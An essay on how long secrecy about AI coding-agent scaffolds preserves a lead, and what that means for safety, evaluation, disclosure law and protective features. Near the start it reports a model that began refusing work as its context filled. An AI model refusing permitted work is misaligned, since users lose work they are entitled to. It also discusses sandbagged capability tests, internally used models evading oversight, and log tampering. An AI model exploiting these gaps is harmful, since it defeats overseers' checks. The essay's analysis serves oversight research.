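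New models create another delay. When Cursor gets early access to a model, its engineers spend weeks adapting the scaffold. One model began refusing work as its context window filled up, and they reduced the problem by changing the prompt. The model's own developer can start earlier, and OpenAI can send new prompts and settings to Codex users on release day. A rival without early access can't begin until the model is public.

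Suppose adapting a scaffold to each new model takes three weeks, and a new model comes out every twelve weeks. Even if the rival had perfectly copied the previous version, its scaffold would be poorly adapted a quarter of the time. Automated methods could shorten this considerably, given that Lin and colleagues needed only 32 hours. Early access also isn't limited to model developers, as Cursor's case shows.

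### Distillation

A rival can also try to copy what an agent does without getting its code. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. To distil a coding agent, the rival would give it thousands of tasks and record its messages, tool requests and results. The rival would then discard the failed attempts and train its own model to produce the same actions in the same situations.

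The recordings show the combined effect of the model and the scaffold. If Claude Code reliably runs the tests after an edit, the imitating model can learn to do the same, whether that behaviour came from Claude's training or from an instruction in the prompt. This could give a rival some of the behaviour that a copied scaffold lacks.

Distillation can't recover anything that never appears in the recordings, such as failed experiments or summaries that OpenAI encrypts. Companies can also interfere with distillation, for instance by adding fake tool definitions like those in the leaked Claude Code source. The recorded actions also use the original agent's tools, so the new model may learn to depend on them. *CoTrace* reports a drop after supervised training, which suggests this could be a serious problem.

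Developers often distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model is contentious. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, although OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models. Hiding a scaffold's code doesn't prevent distillation, because anyone who can use a public agent can also record what it does.

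### When models absorb scaffold techniques

A scaffold secret can also lose its value without anyone copying it, because the next model may no longer need it. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how developers build techniques from the software around a model into the model itself.

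Their main example is chain-of-thought prompting. Users discovered that language models gave better answers when told to reason step by step. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train this behaviour into o1, which reasons before answering without being told to. A company with a secret collection of excellent step-by-step prompts would have lost much of its advantage when o1 came out.

In an earlier example, DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go using one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning. AlphaGo Zero combined them in a single network and beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. It needed 72 hours of training on 4 specialised chips to surpass the older system, which had used 48 chips over several months. AlphaGo Zero also learned entirely by playing against itself, so combining the networks accounted for only part of the improvement.

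Coding scaffolds have changed in the same way. In late 2024, Cursor's scaffold showed the model any code errors after each edit, gave it more of a file when it asked to read too few lines, and limited how many tools it could call in one turn. Heule and Katz say that most of these aids are "long gone" because newer models don't need them. LangChain likewise removed planning from the default version of Deep Agents. Dai interprets this as a decision to treat planning as something a particular model may need rather than a feature every agent should have.

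Anthropic's engineers have also removed parts of their scaffolds. *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks* reports their view that each part of a scaffold reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone. With Claude Opus 4.6, they dropped the step that split long projects into short stages, because the model could stay on course without it.

A secret scaffolding method can lose its value before rivals work it out, because newer models may not need it. Suppose rivals would take nine months to work out a hidden planning method, but the next generation of models makes it unnecessary after five. Secrecy then benefits the company for at most five months.

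New models also create opportunities for new scaffold designs. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes letting Claude write code that calls tools and filters the results, so that only useful output enters its context. This raised Opus 4.6's accuracy on BrowseComp, a web research test, from 45.3% to 61.6%. The model took over a decision that the scaffold used to make, but it needed a scaffold that allowed this. A developer that wants to stay ahead through secret scaffolds therefore has to keep finding new techniques as old ones become obsolete.

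Once a technique is part of a model, its developer can protect it as it protects the weights. OpenAI now builds compaction into its models and servers, and says that ordinary scaffolds could once do only a weaker version. Rivals can no longer learn how it works by reading Codex's source code, though anyone who pays for the model can use it. Rivals may still develop their own version quickly. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and kept its detailed reasoning hidden, but by November DeepSeek had announced R1, a reasoning model that beat o1 on two mathematics benchmarks. A week later, Alibaba released a reasoning model that anyone could download.

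## Can secrecy about scaffolds buy a lead long enough to matter for safety?

Keeping a scaffold secret could add a few months to a developer's lead if nothing leaked and only one rival was close behind. With several rivals, it would more likely add weeks. A few months would cover the waiting periods that AI companies were discussing in late 2026, but not the year or more that some writers think safety work will need. Secrets about how to train models may be worth much more. The scaffolds most worth keeping secret are those that speed up a developer's own research.

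### How long is long enough?

A lead matters for safety only if the developer uses the time for testing and safety work before a rival catches up. A company that is three months ahead and uses all three months to build its next model sooner gets no safety benefit from its lead.

One yardstick is the waiting period in a possible law that Anthropic's chief executive outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company that builds the most advanced models could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The aim is to prevent runaway recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor without human involvement.

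The law would bind every company it covered, so none would need a lead over the others to comply, but a company that waited by itself would need one to avoid falling behind. Anthropic has chosen a much shorter wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, so even six weeks is enough for some useful work.

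Other goals need far more time. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay on the race to build superintelligence, calls a lead of one to two years a reasonable margin for safety, but says one to two months would leave "no room at all to get safety right". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

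A two-week lead would therefore be enough for Anthropic's current commitment, and two or three months would be enough for Amodei's proposed wait, but Aschenbrenner would want at least a year.

### A simple model of a secret

Suppose a developer keeps a scaffold technique secret and one rival is close behind. The rival might rediscover the technique, at a rate *r*, or learn it through a leak, at a rate *k*. If rediscovery alone would take six months on average, *r* is 1/6 per month. If a leak alone would take three months on average, *k* is 1/3 per month.

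Either event ends the lead, so their rates add. The probability that the developer is still ahead after *t* months is e^(−(*r*+*k*)*t*), and the average lead is 1/(*r*+*k*). In this example, that is 1/(1/6 + 1/3), or two months. Perfect secrecy would make *k* zero and raise the average lead to 1/*r*, or six months.

More rivals shorten the lead here too. If three independent rivals would each take six months on average to catch up, the first will do so in two months on average. In this model, a secret that never leaks lasts no longer against three rivals than a leaky one does against a single rival.

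| Situation | Average lead | Chance of lasting 60 days | Chance of lasting 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival, with leaks | 2 months | 37% | 22% |
| One rival, no leaks | 6 months | 72% | 61% |
| Three rivals, with separate leaks to each | 20 days | 5% | 1% |
| Three rivals, no leaks | 2 months | 37% | 22% |

For a developer planning a safety test, the chance that its lead will outlast the test matters more than the average lead. With an average lead of two months, a rival would catch up before the end of a 60-day wait nearly two times in three. The developer would have no reliable way to know in advance whether this would happen.

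In the model, the chance of rediscovery is the same every month, but in practice it probably rises as other researchers publish related work. The model also treats rivals as independent, although they read the same papers and hire from the same pool of engineers. Three similar rivals may therefore take longer to find an idea than three independent ones would, and if one finds it, the others may soon follow.

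It also leaves out the time a rival needs to build the technique after learning of it. If building takes another month, every average in the table rises by a month, but the benefit of secrecy stays the same. The first rival to match a new coding feature needed about three months. If most of that time went to building, hiding the idea better would have made little difference.

Nobody has measured *r* or *k* for agent scaffolds, so the values here are only illustrations. The best real test of *k* is the Claude Code leak. There was no clear jump in copying afterwards, which suggests that secrecy about the code was not the main thing holding rivals back.

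### What a better scaffold is worth in time

A rival can also catch up without learning the secret, because its models and methods keep improving in other ways. Suppose a scaffold makes a developer's agents *g* times as efficient, so that they do the same work with 1/*g* of the computing power. If the whole field becomes *p* times as efficient each year, a rival without the scaffold reaches the developer's present level after *t* years, where *p*^*t* = *g*, so *t* = ln *g*/ln *p*.

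*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that pace, a scaffold that doubles efficiency equals 4.6 months of progress (ln 2/ln 6 years). Aschenbrenner's 2024 estimate was slower, about a factor of 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) a year, which would make the same scaffold equal to 7.2 months of progress. If progress becomes twice as fast as Ho and colleagues estimated, the yearly factor rises from 6 to 36 and the scaffold equals 2.3 months of progress.

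The next table rearranges the formula to show the efficiency gain a secret scaffold would need to provide a lead of a given length.

| Lead wanted | Gain needed at sixfold progress a year | Gain needed if progress is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.07 times | 1.15 times |
| 60 days | 1.34 times | 1.80 times |
| 90 days | 1.56 times | 2.42 times |
| 1 year | 6 times | 36 times |

These figures are upper limits, because the lead ends sooner if a rival finds the technique. With one rival and a scaffold worth 4.6 months, combining the two calculations gives an average lead of 3.2 months under perfect secrecy, down from six, and 1.8 months with leaks, down from two. Secrecy then adds about six weeks to the lead, down from four months in the first model.

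The value of keeping a scaffold secret depends on how much better it is than the best one a rival already has. In the autumn 2026 benchmarks, that difference was a few points at most for Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding scaffolds. Scaffolds differ much more in cost, but this doesn't strengthen the case for secrecy either, since some of the cheapest are open source. Doubling efficiency in a way rivals can't get elsewhere would give a coding product already on sale a very large advantage.

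A single value of *g* also hides differences between tasks. A scaffold might make an agent five times as efficient at long command-line jobs and no better at short ones. A developer could then lead by months in one skill and not at all in another. That lead may still matter if the skill is dangerous.

### Scaffolds that speed up research

An AI company can keep a tool for its own researchers secret for longer than a product, because it doesn't have to give the tool to customers. For example, an internal scaffold might let agents take a researcher's idea for making training more efficient, write the code, run a small experiment, restart it after a crash, compare the result with earlier ones and suggest what to try next. The scaffold might also contain years of notes on failed experiments. Outsiders would see only that the company's models were improving.

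If the company works *s* times as fast as a rival for *L* months, it gains a lead of (*s* − 1)*L* months, measured at the rival's pace. For example, working 1.5 times as fast for six months gains three months. If the scaffold then leaks, the company doesn't lose this whole lead at once. Even if the rival starts working at the same speed, it needs (*s* − 1)*L*/*s* months, or two months in this example, to reach the level the company had reached when the scaffold leaked.

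*s* has to be measured relative to the rival's speed. If research agents double the speed of both companies, neither gains a lead. This makes the formula hard to apply, because outsiders rarely know how fast even one company is moving. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed evidence available.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use the models.

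Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The public evidence is mostly an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

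METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and said this was very uncertain. If the total is exactly twofold, AI raised Anthropic's speed to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. Over a year, that adds 9.6 months of progress ((1.8 − 1) × 12). The lead gained would be shorter, because other developers also use AI in their research. The 9.6 months also include everything AI contributes, such as better models, and METR did not publish a separate estimate for scaffolds.

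METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version, and described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

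METR was able to list the kinds of evidence it could not publish, which included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

The list suggests that Anthropic was mainly protecting knowledge about training and the research process, not the design of Claude Code or other products. Some of the redacted details may still concern internal scaffolds, because a company that found a good way for agents to run experiments would probably describe it as removing a bottleneck. Outsiders can't tell from the published version whether any do. The redactions show that Anthropic valued secrecy about its research, but they don't show how long that secrecy could preserve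 a lead.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Anthropic published its report in August, so part of any head start from research tools may have passed before outsiders knew the tools were having much effect.

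### How much could a secret research scaffold add?

When researchers become more productive, their company's progress speeds up by a smaller factor than their productivity does. Cotra (2026) explains this with a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and find better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the boost to labour has to be the square of the boost to algorithms. To allow for uncertainty in the size of the speed-up, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times for algorithms, which means 4 to 9 times for labour.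 Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the boost to labour needed by late 2026 might be about 10 times.

The same assumptions imply that better algorithms normally account for half to two-thirds of progress, which allows a rough estimate of how much time a secret scaffold would gain. Suppose a scaffold doubles what each researcher can do. Algorithms would then improve 41% faster (a factor of √2), and overall progress would speed up by 21% to 28%. A company that kept the scaffold secret for six months would gain about 38 to 50 days. Over a year it would gain about 76 to 101 days, which is close to Amodei's proposed wait. Diminishing returns would reduce both figures.

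Doubling researchers' output is a demanding assumption. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. If Kwa is right, a scaffold that doubled output again would need to have nearly as large an effect as Kwa's minimum estimate for all of Anthropic's coding agents, on top of tools that rivals can already buy.

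Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Staff were also judging a model that outsiders could not use, so much of the benefit may have come from its weights. A rival with the same scaffold but a weaker model would not get the same result.

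Google used AlphaEvolve privately for at least a year, and it cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If training time were the only limit on progress, that saving would be worth a lead of about four days over a year. AlphaEvolve's other uses added to its value, but the example shows that a tool can be useful and secret for a long time without creating a large lead.

Even a small head start could matter more in future if better models speed up the research that produces the next models. The capability gap between two companies can then grow even if the time between them stays the same. If the pace of progress doubles, a two-month lead represents as much progress as a four-month lead did before. Cotra thinks this process could compound very quickly, though limits on computing power or a shortage of new ideas could slow it.

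### Are training secrets worth more?

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that protecting algorithmic secrets was even more urgent than protecting weights. He meant mainly secrets about training, such as new forms of reinforcement learning and ways to create data. A thief who learns how to train better models can keep using that knowledge, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. Aschenbrenner estimated that the algorithmic secrets American companies would develop on the way to human-level AI could be worth as much to a rival as 10 to 100 times more computing power.

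At sixfold progress a year, efficiency gains of 10 to 100 times would be worth about 15 to 31 months. They could provide the one to two years that Aschenbrenner considers necessary for safety, while a scaffold that doubled efficiency could not. Aschenbrenner counts scaffolds separately, under "unhobbling", which covers techniques that let a model make better use of the abilities it already has, so the estimate of 10 to 100 times is a poor argument for hiding a coding agent's source code.

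Aschenbrenner also argued that AI companies can keep secrets. He pointed out that some trading firms protect their methods even though an employee could explain them to a competitor in an hour. Perhaps only dozens of people at an AI company need to know how a particular breakthrough works, so the company could vet and monitor them closely. Even if this slowed research by 10%, he thought the United States would be better off than if it lost everything to spies.

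This argument is about countries and doesn't easily apply to companies. If American developers shared a training method with each other and hid it from China, the United States would have a lead over China, but no American developer would have a lead over the others. The safety benefit would depend on whether the American companies agreed to slow down or kept racing each other.

Aschenbrenner expected the best closed models to pull well ahead of open ones unless secrets leaked. By late 2026, the best open-weight models were still only a few months behind on general benchmarks. That could mean the secrets leaked, rivals rediscovered them, or they were less valuable than Aschenbrenner thought. But Shlegeris (2026), in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, points out that developers of open-weight models probably used a lot of distillation, so they may be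 further behind in algorithms than their benchmark scores suggest.

In that essay, published in May 2026, Shlegeris, who works on AI safety outside the major companies, asked how far into the future an outside safety researcher would have to see to learn as much as an employee knows today. Shlegeris guessed about two and a half months, similar to the median answer from the company staff Shlegeris had asked. The estimate is for a well-connected outsider who wants to reduce AI risk, so it doesn't measure how long a rival would need to copy anything. It does suggest that most safety-relevant information doesn't stay inside companies for very long.

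Shlegeris considers algorithms and model designs the least important kind of inside information for safety. He puts more value on what employees learn about how companies train models to behave well, how they handle signs of misbehaviour, and how reliable particular decision-makers are. He and Aschenbrenner could both be right about many of the same secrets, since a secret can be very valuable to a competitor but almost useless to a safety researcher.

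Some training secrets have lasted much longer than two and a half months. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. It kept o1 secret for about ten months, and DeepSeek then took about a fifth as long to announce a comparable model. As with AlphaEvolve, most of the delay came before rivals knew the new system existed.

A company can hide the existence of a scaffold that only its researchers use, but not one that it sells. Shlegeris thinks that competition now forces companies to release models soon after finishing them, which makes another ten-month secret less likely. That could change if one company's research agents put it far ahead, because it would have less need to release its best models. Its rivals would then learn less about what was possible.

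### Spending a lead on safety

A developer can't decide to use a lead for safety unless it knows it has one. Shlegeris heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the training method behind o1. If so, OpenAI had more time than it realised. Secrecy makes this mistake more likely because each company has to guess how far the others have got.

Waiting may slow AI development less than expected. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, modelled several of Amodei's proposals. They estimated that waiting 60 to 90 days before using each improved model in research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Postponing one training run by six weeks would delay it by only two or three days, because other research would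 continue, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

If those delays affected only one company, a two-month lead would roughly cover the 60-to-90-day wait up to the point when AI could do all AI research. Anthropic's current measures would use up less than three weeks of that lead. Later milestones would be delayed more because the company would have to wait again with each new model. Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are limited because researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Their analysis used the same forecasting model, so its agreement with the estimates above isn't independent evidence.

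Critics think companies will give up too little of their lead for safety. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day wait inadequate and compared it to slowing a car slightly near a cliff in thick fog. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it may lengthen the wait. The Straits Times links the short wait to pressure from investors, who want Anthropic to keep up with its competitors.

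Amodei also acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices but speeds up the whole field by being ahead. A research scaffold creates the same problem, because it produces a lead by bringing powerful AI closer. Suppose a dangerous capability is 12 months away at the normal pace, and a secret scaffold makes one developer 25% faster. That developer gets there in 9.6 months, 2.4 months ahead of rivals working at the normal pace. If it uses the whole lead for safety work before going further, it gains time to study the system, and no one moves past that point sooner than they would have without the scaffold. If it waits only 14 days, about a fifth of the lead, it moves on almost two months earlier than anyone would have without the scaffold.

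## What does secrecy about scaffolds cost?

When a company hides a scaffold, outside testers may underestimate what its model can do, regulators and researchers may be unable to judge a system that nobody has described to them, and safety features may reach other products later. The first two problems are greatest for scaffolds that never leave the company. The third seems small so far, because developers have often ignored protective designs whose code was public.

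### Testing a model with the wrong scaffold

A model that fails a test in one scaffold might pass it in a better one, so a low score shows only the least the model can do. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a leaderboard on which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve half of a set of dangerous tasks, and its model gets the same two scores on that set with the two scaffolds. An outside tester using the standard scaffold would report 45.9%, and the company could release the model without the safeguards, even though the model would be over the threshold in the company's own scaffold.

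The tester's error can grow on longer jobs. Suppose a harmful project has five independent stages, each as hard as one of these tasks, and fails if any stage fails. The tester would estimate a 2.0% chance of success (0.459⁵), but the chance with the better scaffold would be 5.2% (0.554⁵), more than two and a half times as high.

A tester could avoid this error by paying to use Claude Code, since running a scaffold doesn't require its source code. Product scaffolds also don't always help. METR found no significant difference between Claude Code and a very simple loop. The error is harder to avoid when a company's best scaffold is internal, because outsiders can't run it and may not know it exists.

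The EU's code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models sets a standard for elicitation, which is testers' term for getting a model to perform as well as it can. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and the examples include scaffolding and tools. The methods must also match the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it. A company that runs a model in a powerful internal scaffold would find it hard to justify testing the model only in a weak one.

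### The case for disclosure in benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues want benchmarks to require a "Harness Card" describing the scaffold with every agent submission. The card has seven parts, shown here with the settings of the most elaborate scaffold in their experiment.

| Part | What the developer would disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, and its limits on time and steps | An isolated container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
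| Tools | The available tools and the form of error messages | Only tools relevant to the task |
| Context | How much the model reads and what the scaffold shortens | 32,000 tokens, with summaries of older steps |
| Scheduling | When the agent retries, delegates or stops | Up to three attempts after a tool fails |
| Observability | The records that the scaffold keeps | Full logs and the last ten checkpoints |
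| Verification | Checks on the agent's work | Self-checks and detection of repeated actions |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | A list of permitted tools |

The experiment ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. Moving from the simplest scaffold to the most elaborate raised GLM-5.1's score from 52.5% to 65.5%, and GPT-5.4's and Kimi K2.6's by 8.5 points each. Within any one scaffold, the three models scored within 5 points of each other.

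The logs show likely reasons why a tester with a poor scaffold would underestimate these models. In the simplest scaffold, the agent often found a plausible fix but ran out of steps or lost track of what it had learned. The most elaborate scaffold caught failed edits and test commands that hadn't tested anything, so the model could correct them.

Zhang and colleagues found that the variance of the scores (the average squared distance from the mean) averaged 18.5 when only the scaffold changed and 2.4 when only the model changed, a ratio of 7.8. They don't claim that this ratio holds in general, and their design favoured a high one because they chose models with nearly equal scores on another leaderboard and deliberately built different scaffolds. Dan and colleagues used other models and scaffolds and found that the model explained more of the variation than the scaffold did.

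The models' order also changed between scaffolds in six of nine comparisons. Three of those reversals depend on a half-point difference, or one attempt out of 200. The experiment is stronger evidence that a scaffold can change a score than evidence that it changes which model is best.

One objection is that benchmarks could run every model in the same scaffold. Zhang and colleagues accept this as a valid way to compare models, but point out that any standard scaffold will suit some models better than others. A further drawback for safety tests is that the standard scaffold may not be the best one for any of the models. Zhang and colleagues would also accept a grid of at least two models and two scaffolds, with everything else held constant. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since their own grid of nine combinations cost about $216.

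Another objection is that better models will make scaffolds unimportant. One reply is that Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code, rather than removing them, as its models improved. The wider evidence is more mixed. Scaffolds now make little difference to bug-fixing but still make a large one to long command-line jobs.

Disclosing scaffolds may not stop a developer from choosing whichever one gives the result it wants. The developer wants a high score on a leaderboard but may prefer a low score in a test for dangerous abilities, which a scaffold with a short time limit and no retries would help produce. A card describing the scaffold would at least let readers notice those settings.

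A developer could fill in the card without publishing any code, but the card might still help rivals by revealing that an unfamiliar technique exists and works.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

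The law's reporting duties do not mention scaffolds. Its threshold is based only on the computing used in training, so a better scaffold can't bring a smaller model under the law. Developers must explain how they secure the weights of unreleased models, but not how they secure the software around those models. A leak like Claude Code's would not count as a "critical safety incident" unless serious harm followed.

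Developers can redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, as well as details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A company could therefore publish its safety test results but claim the scaffold it used is a trade secret and redact it, leaving readers unable to judge whether the tests were good.

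The public doesn't see the summaries about internal use. They are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials who need the information may read them. According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, the bill required public disclosure of these assessments before it was changed.

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) calls for more detail about scaffolds. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose a systemic risk, normally by the time they put the model on the market. The report includes the system prompt, how the company has used the model to develop or test other models, and how testers elicited its abilities. Signatories must update the report if, for example, new tools make the model so much more capable that the original safety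 argument may no longer hold.

On request, a signatory must also explain in detail, as far as it knows, how the model fits into larger AI systems and how the software components work together, which is close to describing the scaffold. It may not withhold trade secrets from the AI Office's copy of the report, which can omit only what national security law requires it to leave out. The public gets at most a summary without sensitive commercial information. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could start enforcing the rules behind the code on 2 August 2026.

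The EU's system has a gap because a company may use a new model internally for weeks before it owes the AI Office a report on it. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement. A report on an earlier model may give some warning, because it must outline how the company plans to develop that model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems.

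Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single format for internal-use reports that would satisfy California, the EU and New York, whose RAISE Act has similar requirements. They recommend a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. But a new scaffold can raise the risk without a new model. For example, a company might move a model from answering researchers' questions to running hundreds of experiments overnight. A regulator would need to know how many agents are running, what they can change without approval and who reads their logs, and couldn't learn this from the model's name.

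Outside researchers usually know even less. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment, for example, prevent others from checking its conclusion.

### Have protective features spread slowly?

Barbaste and colleagues read source code in April and July 2026, covering three protective features: operating-system sandboxes, file checkpoints, and approval classifiers (models that approve or reject commands).

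| Protection | April, 8 scaffolds | July, 11 scaffolds | July, original 8 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Approval classifier | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Checkpoints after each turn | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The checkpoint count is too low because it leaves out Claude Code's rewind command. The sandbox and classifier readings show which products had the feature in a given month, but not when it first appeared.

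The two scaffolds with built-in sandboxes, Codex and Gemini CLI, had public source code that any other developer could have studied. But by July none of the other six scaffolds had a built-in sandbox, and neither did the three that joined the sample that month. Barbaste and colleagues attribute this to the work required and to developers' choices. A sandbox for three operating systems takes many thousands of lines of code. The developers of Hermes worked on other protections instead, such as scanning files for hidden instructions aimed at the agent. According to Pi's documentation, a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

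Approval classifiers are much simpler. Codex's version, Guardian, gives a separate model session the exact command and a written policy. If the session takes too long or returns a garbled answer, Codex doesn't run the command. Claude Code was the only scaffold in the April sample with a classifier, so in this case the design that spread came from a closed product, though its source had leaked by then. Hermes also has an optional classifier, which the table doesn't count. A comment in its code credits Codex.

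These three features therefore don't show that published designs spread faster than closed ones. Within ninety days, no other developer had added a sandbox like the public ones, while one had added a classifier like the closed product's. Three features are also too few to show that closed designs spread faster, especially since a classifier is much easier to build than a sandbox. Hermes's comment suggests that public code helps developers who already want a feature but doesn't make others want it.

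Keeping the experience behind a protection secret probably matters more than keeping the basic idea secret. Suppose one company has spent a year tuning its classifier, which now wrongly approves 1% of destructive commands, while a rival's new classifier wrongly approves 5%. If the rival's users encounter 10,000 such commands a month, its classifier approves 500 instead of 100. A three-month delay in learning what the first company knows would therefore let through 1,200 more destructive commands. That knowledge might be in test results and records of past mistakes, and not necessarily in either company's source code.

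Users can also add some protections to a closed scaffold from outside. Omnigent, which the software company Databricks published in June 2026, runs other developers' coding agents and applies one set of rules to all of them. It enforces those rules in Claude Code through hooks, and can run Claude Code inside a sandbox that Omnigent provides. This works because Anthropic documents how to connect to Claude Code, even though it doesn't publish the source code.

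### What disclosure can't do

Disclosure can help people who want to misuse AI. A scaffold that makes an agent better at finding security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and someone who can read an approval system's rules can look for ways around them. Both SB 53 and the *Code of Practice* let companies leave such details out of public documents. How much publishing a scaffold would help people misuse AI depends on what they can already get. Free scaffolds perform about as well as the commercial coding products, so publishing the scaffold of one of those products would add little. An internal scaffold that is much better than anything available could be more dangerous to publish.

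Published code also isn't enough to show how an agent behaved in a particular session. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenAI had removed some rules from Codex's newest prompts and was controlling the same behaviour through settings, which someone reading the source code would also need to know.

An independent investigator would therefore need a record of the session. Dai examined Deep Agents, Pi and DeepSeek's dsh and found that none keeps a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the software that wrote it. DeepSeek's dsh has the strongest record of the three and also logs approvals, but an outsider still couldn't tell whether someone had altered the log. Pi keeps its records in ordinary files that the user can change.

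Dai did not study Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI, and acknowledges a research interest in this kind of verification. Dai attributes the gap to these scaffolds serving programmers at their own computers, who have little need to prove to anyone else what happened.

One standard technique would make tampering visible. The scaffold gives each log entry a short code, calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code, and regularly sends the latest code to an outsider. If the company later changes an old entry, the recalculated codes no longer match the one the outsider holds. The technique can't show that an entry was accurate when the scaffold wrote it, or that the scaffold recorded everything.

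### Comparing the options

Developers have choices between publishing everything and hiding everything.

| Option | Testing | Oversight | Spread of protections | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the whole scaffold | Anyone can use it | Anyone can study the design | Immediate | Rivals and misusers get it too |
| Show it only to evaluators and regulators | They can use the best scaffold before release | The public has to trust them | None | Evaluators may depend on the company for access |
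| Publish after a delay | Too late for the release decision | Researchers can check earlier claims | After the delay | The code may be out of date |
| Publish only the protective parts | Little help | The public sees the safeguards but not the agent's abilities | Immediate | Attackers can study the safeguards |

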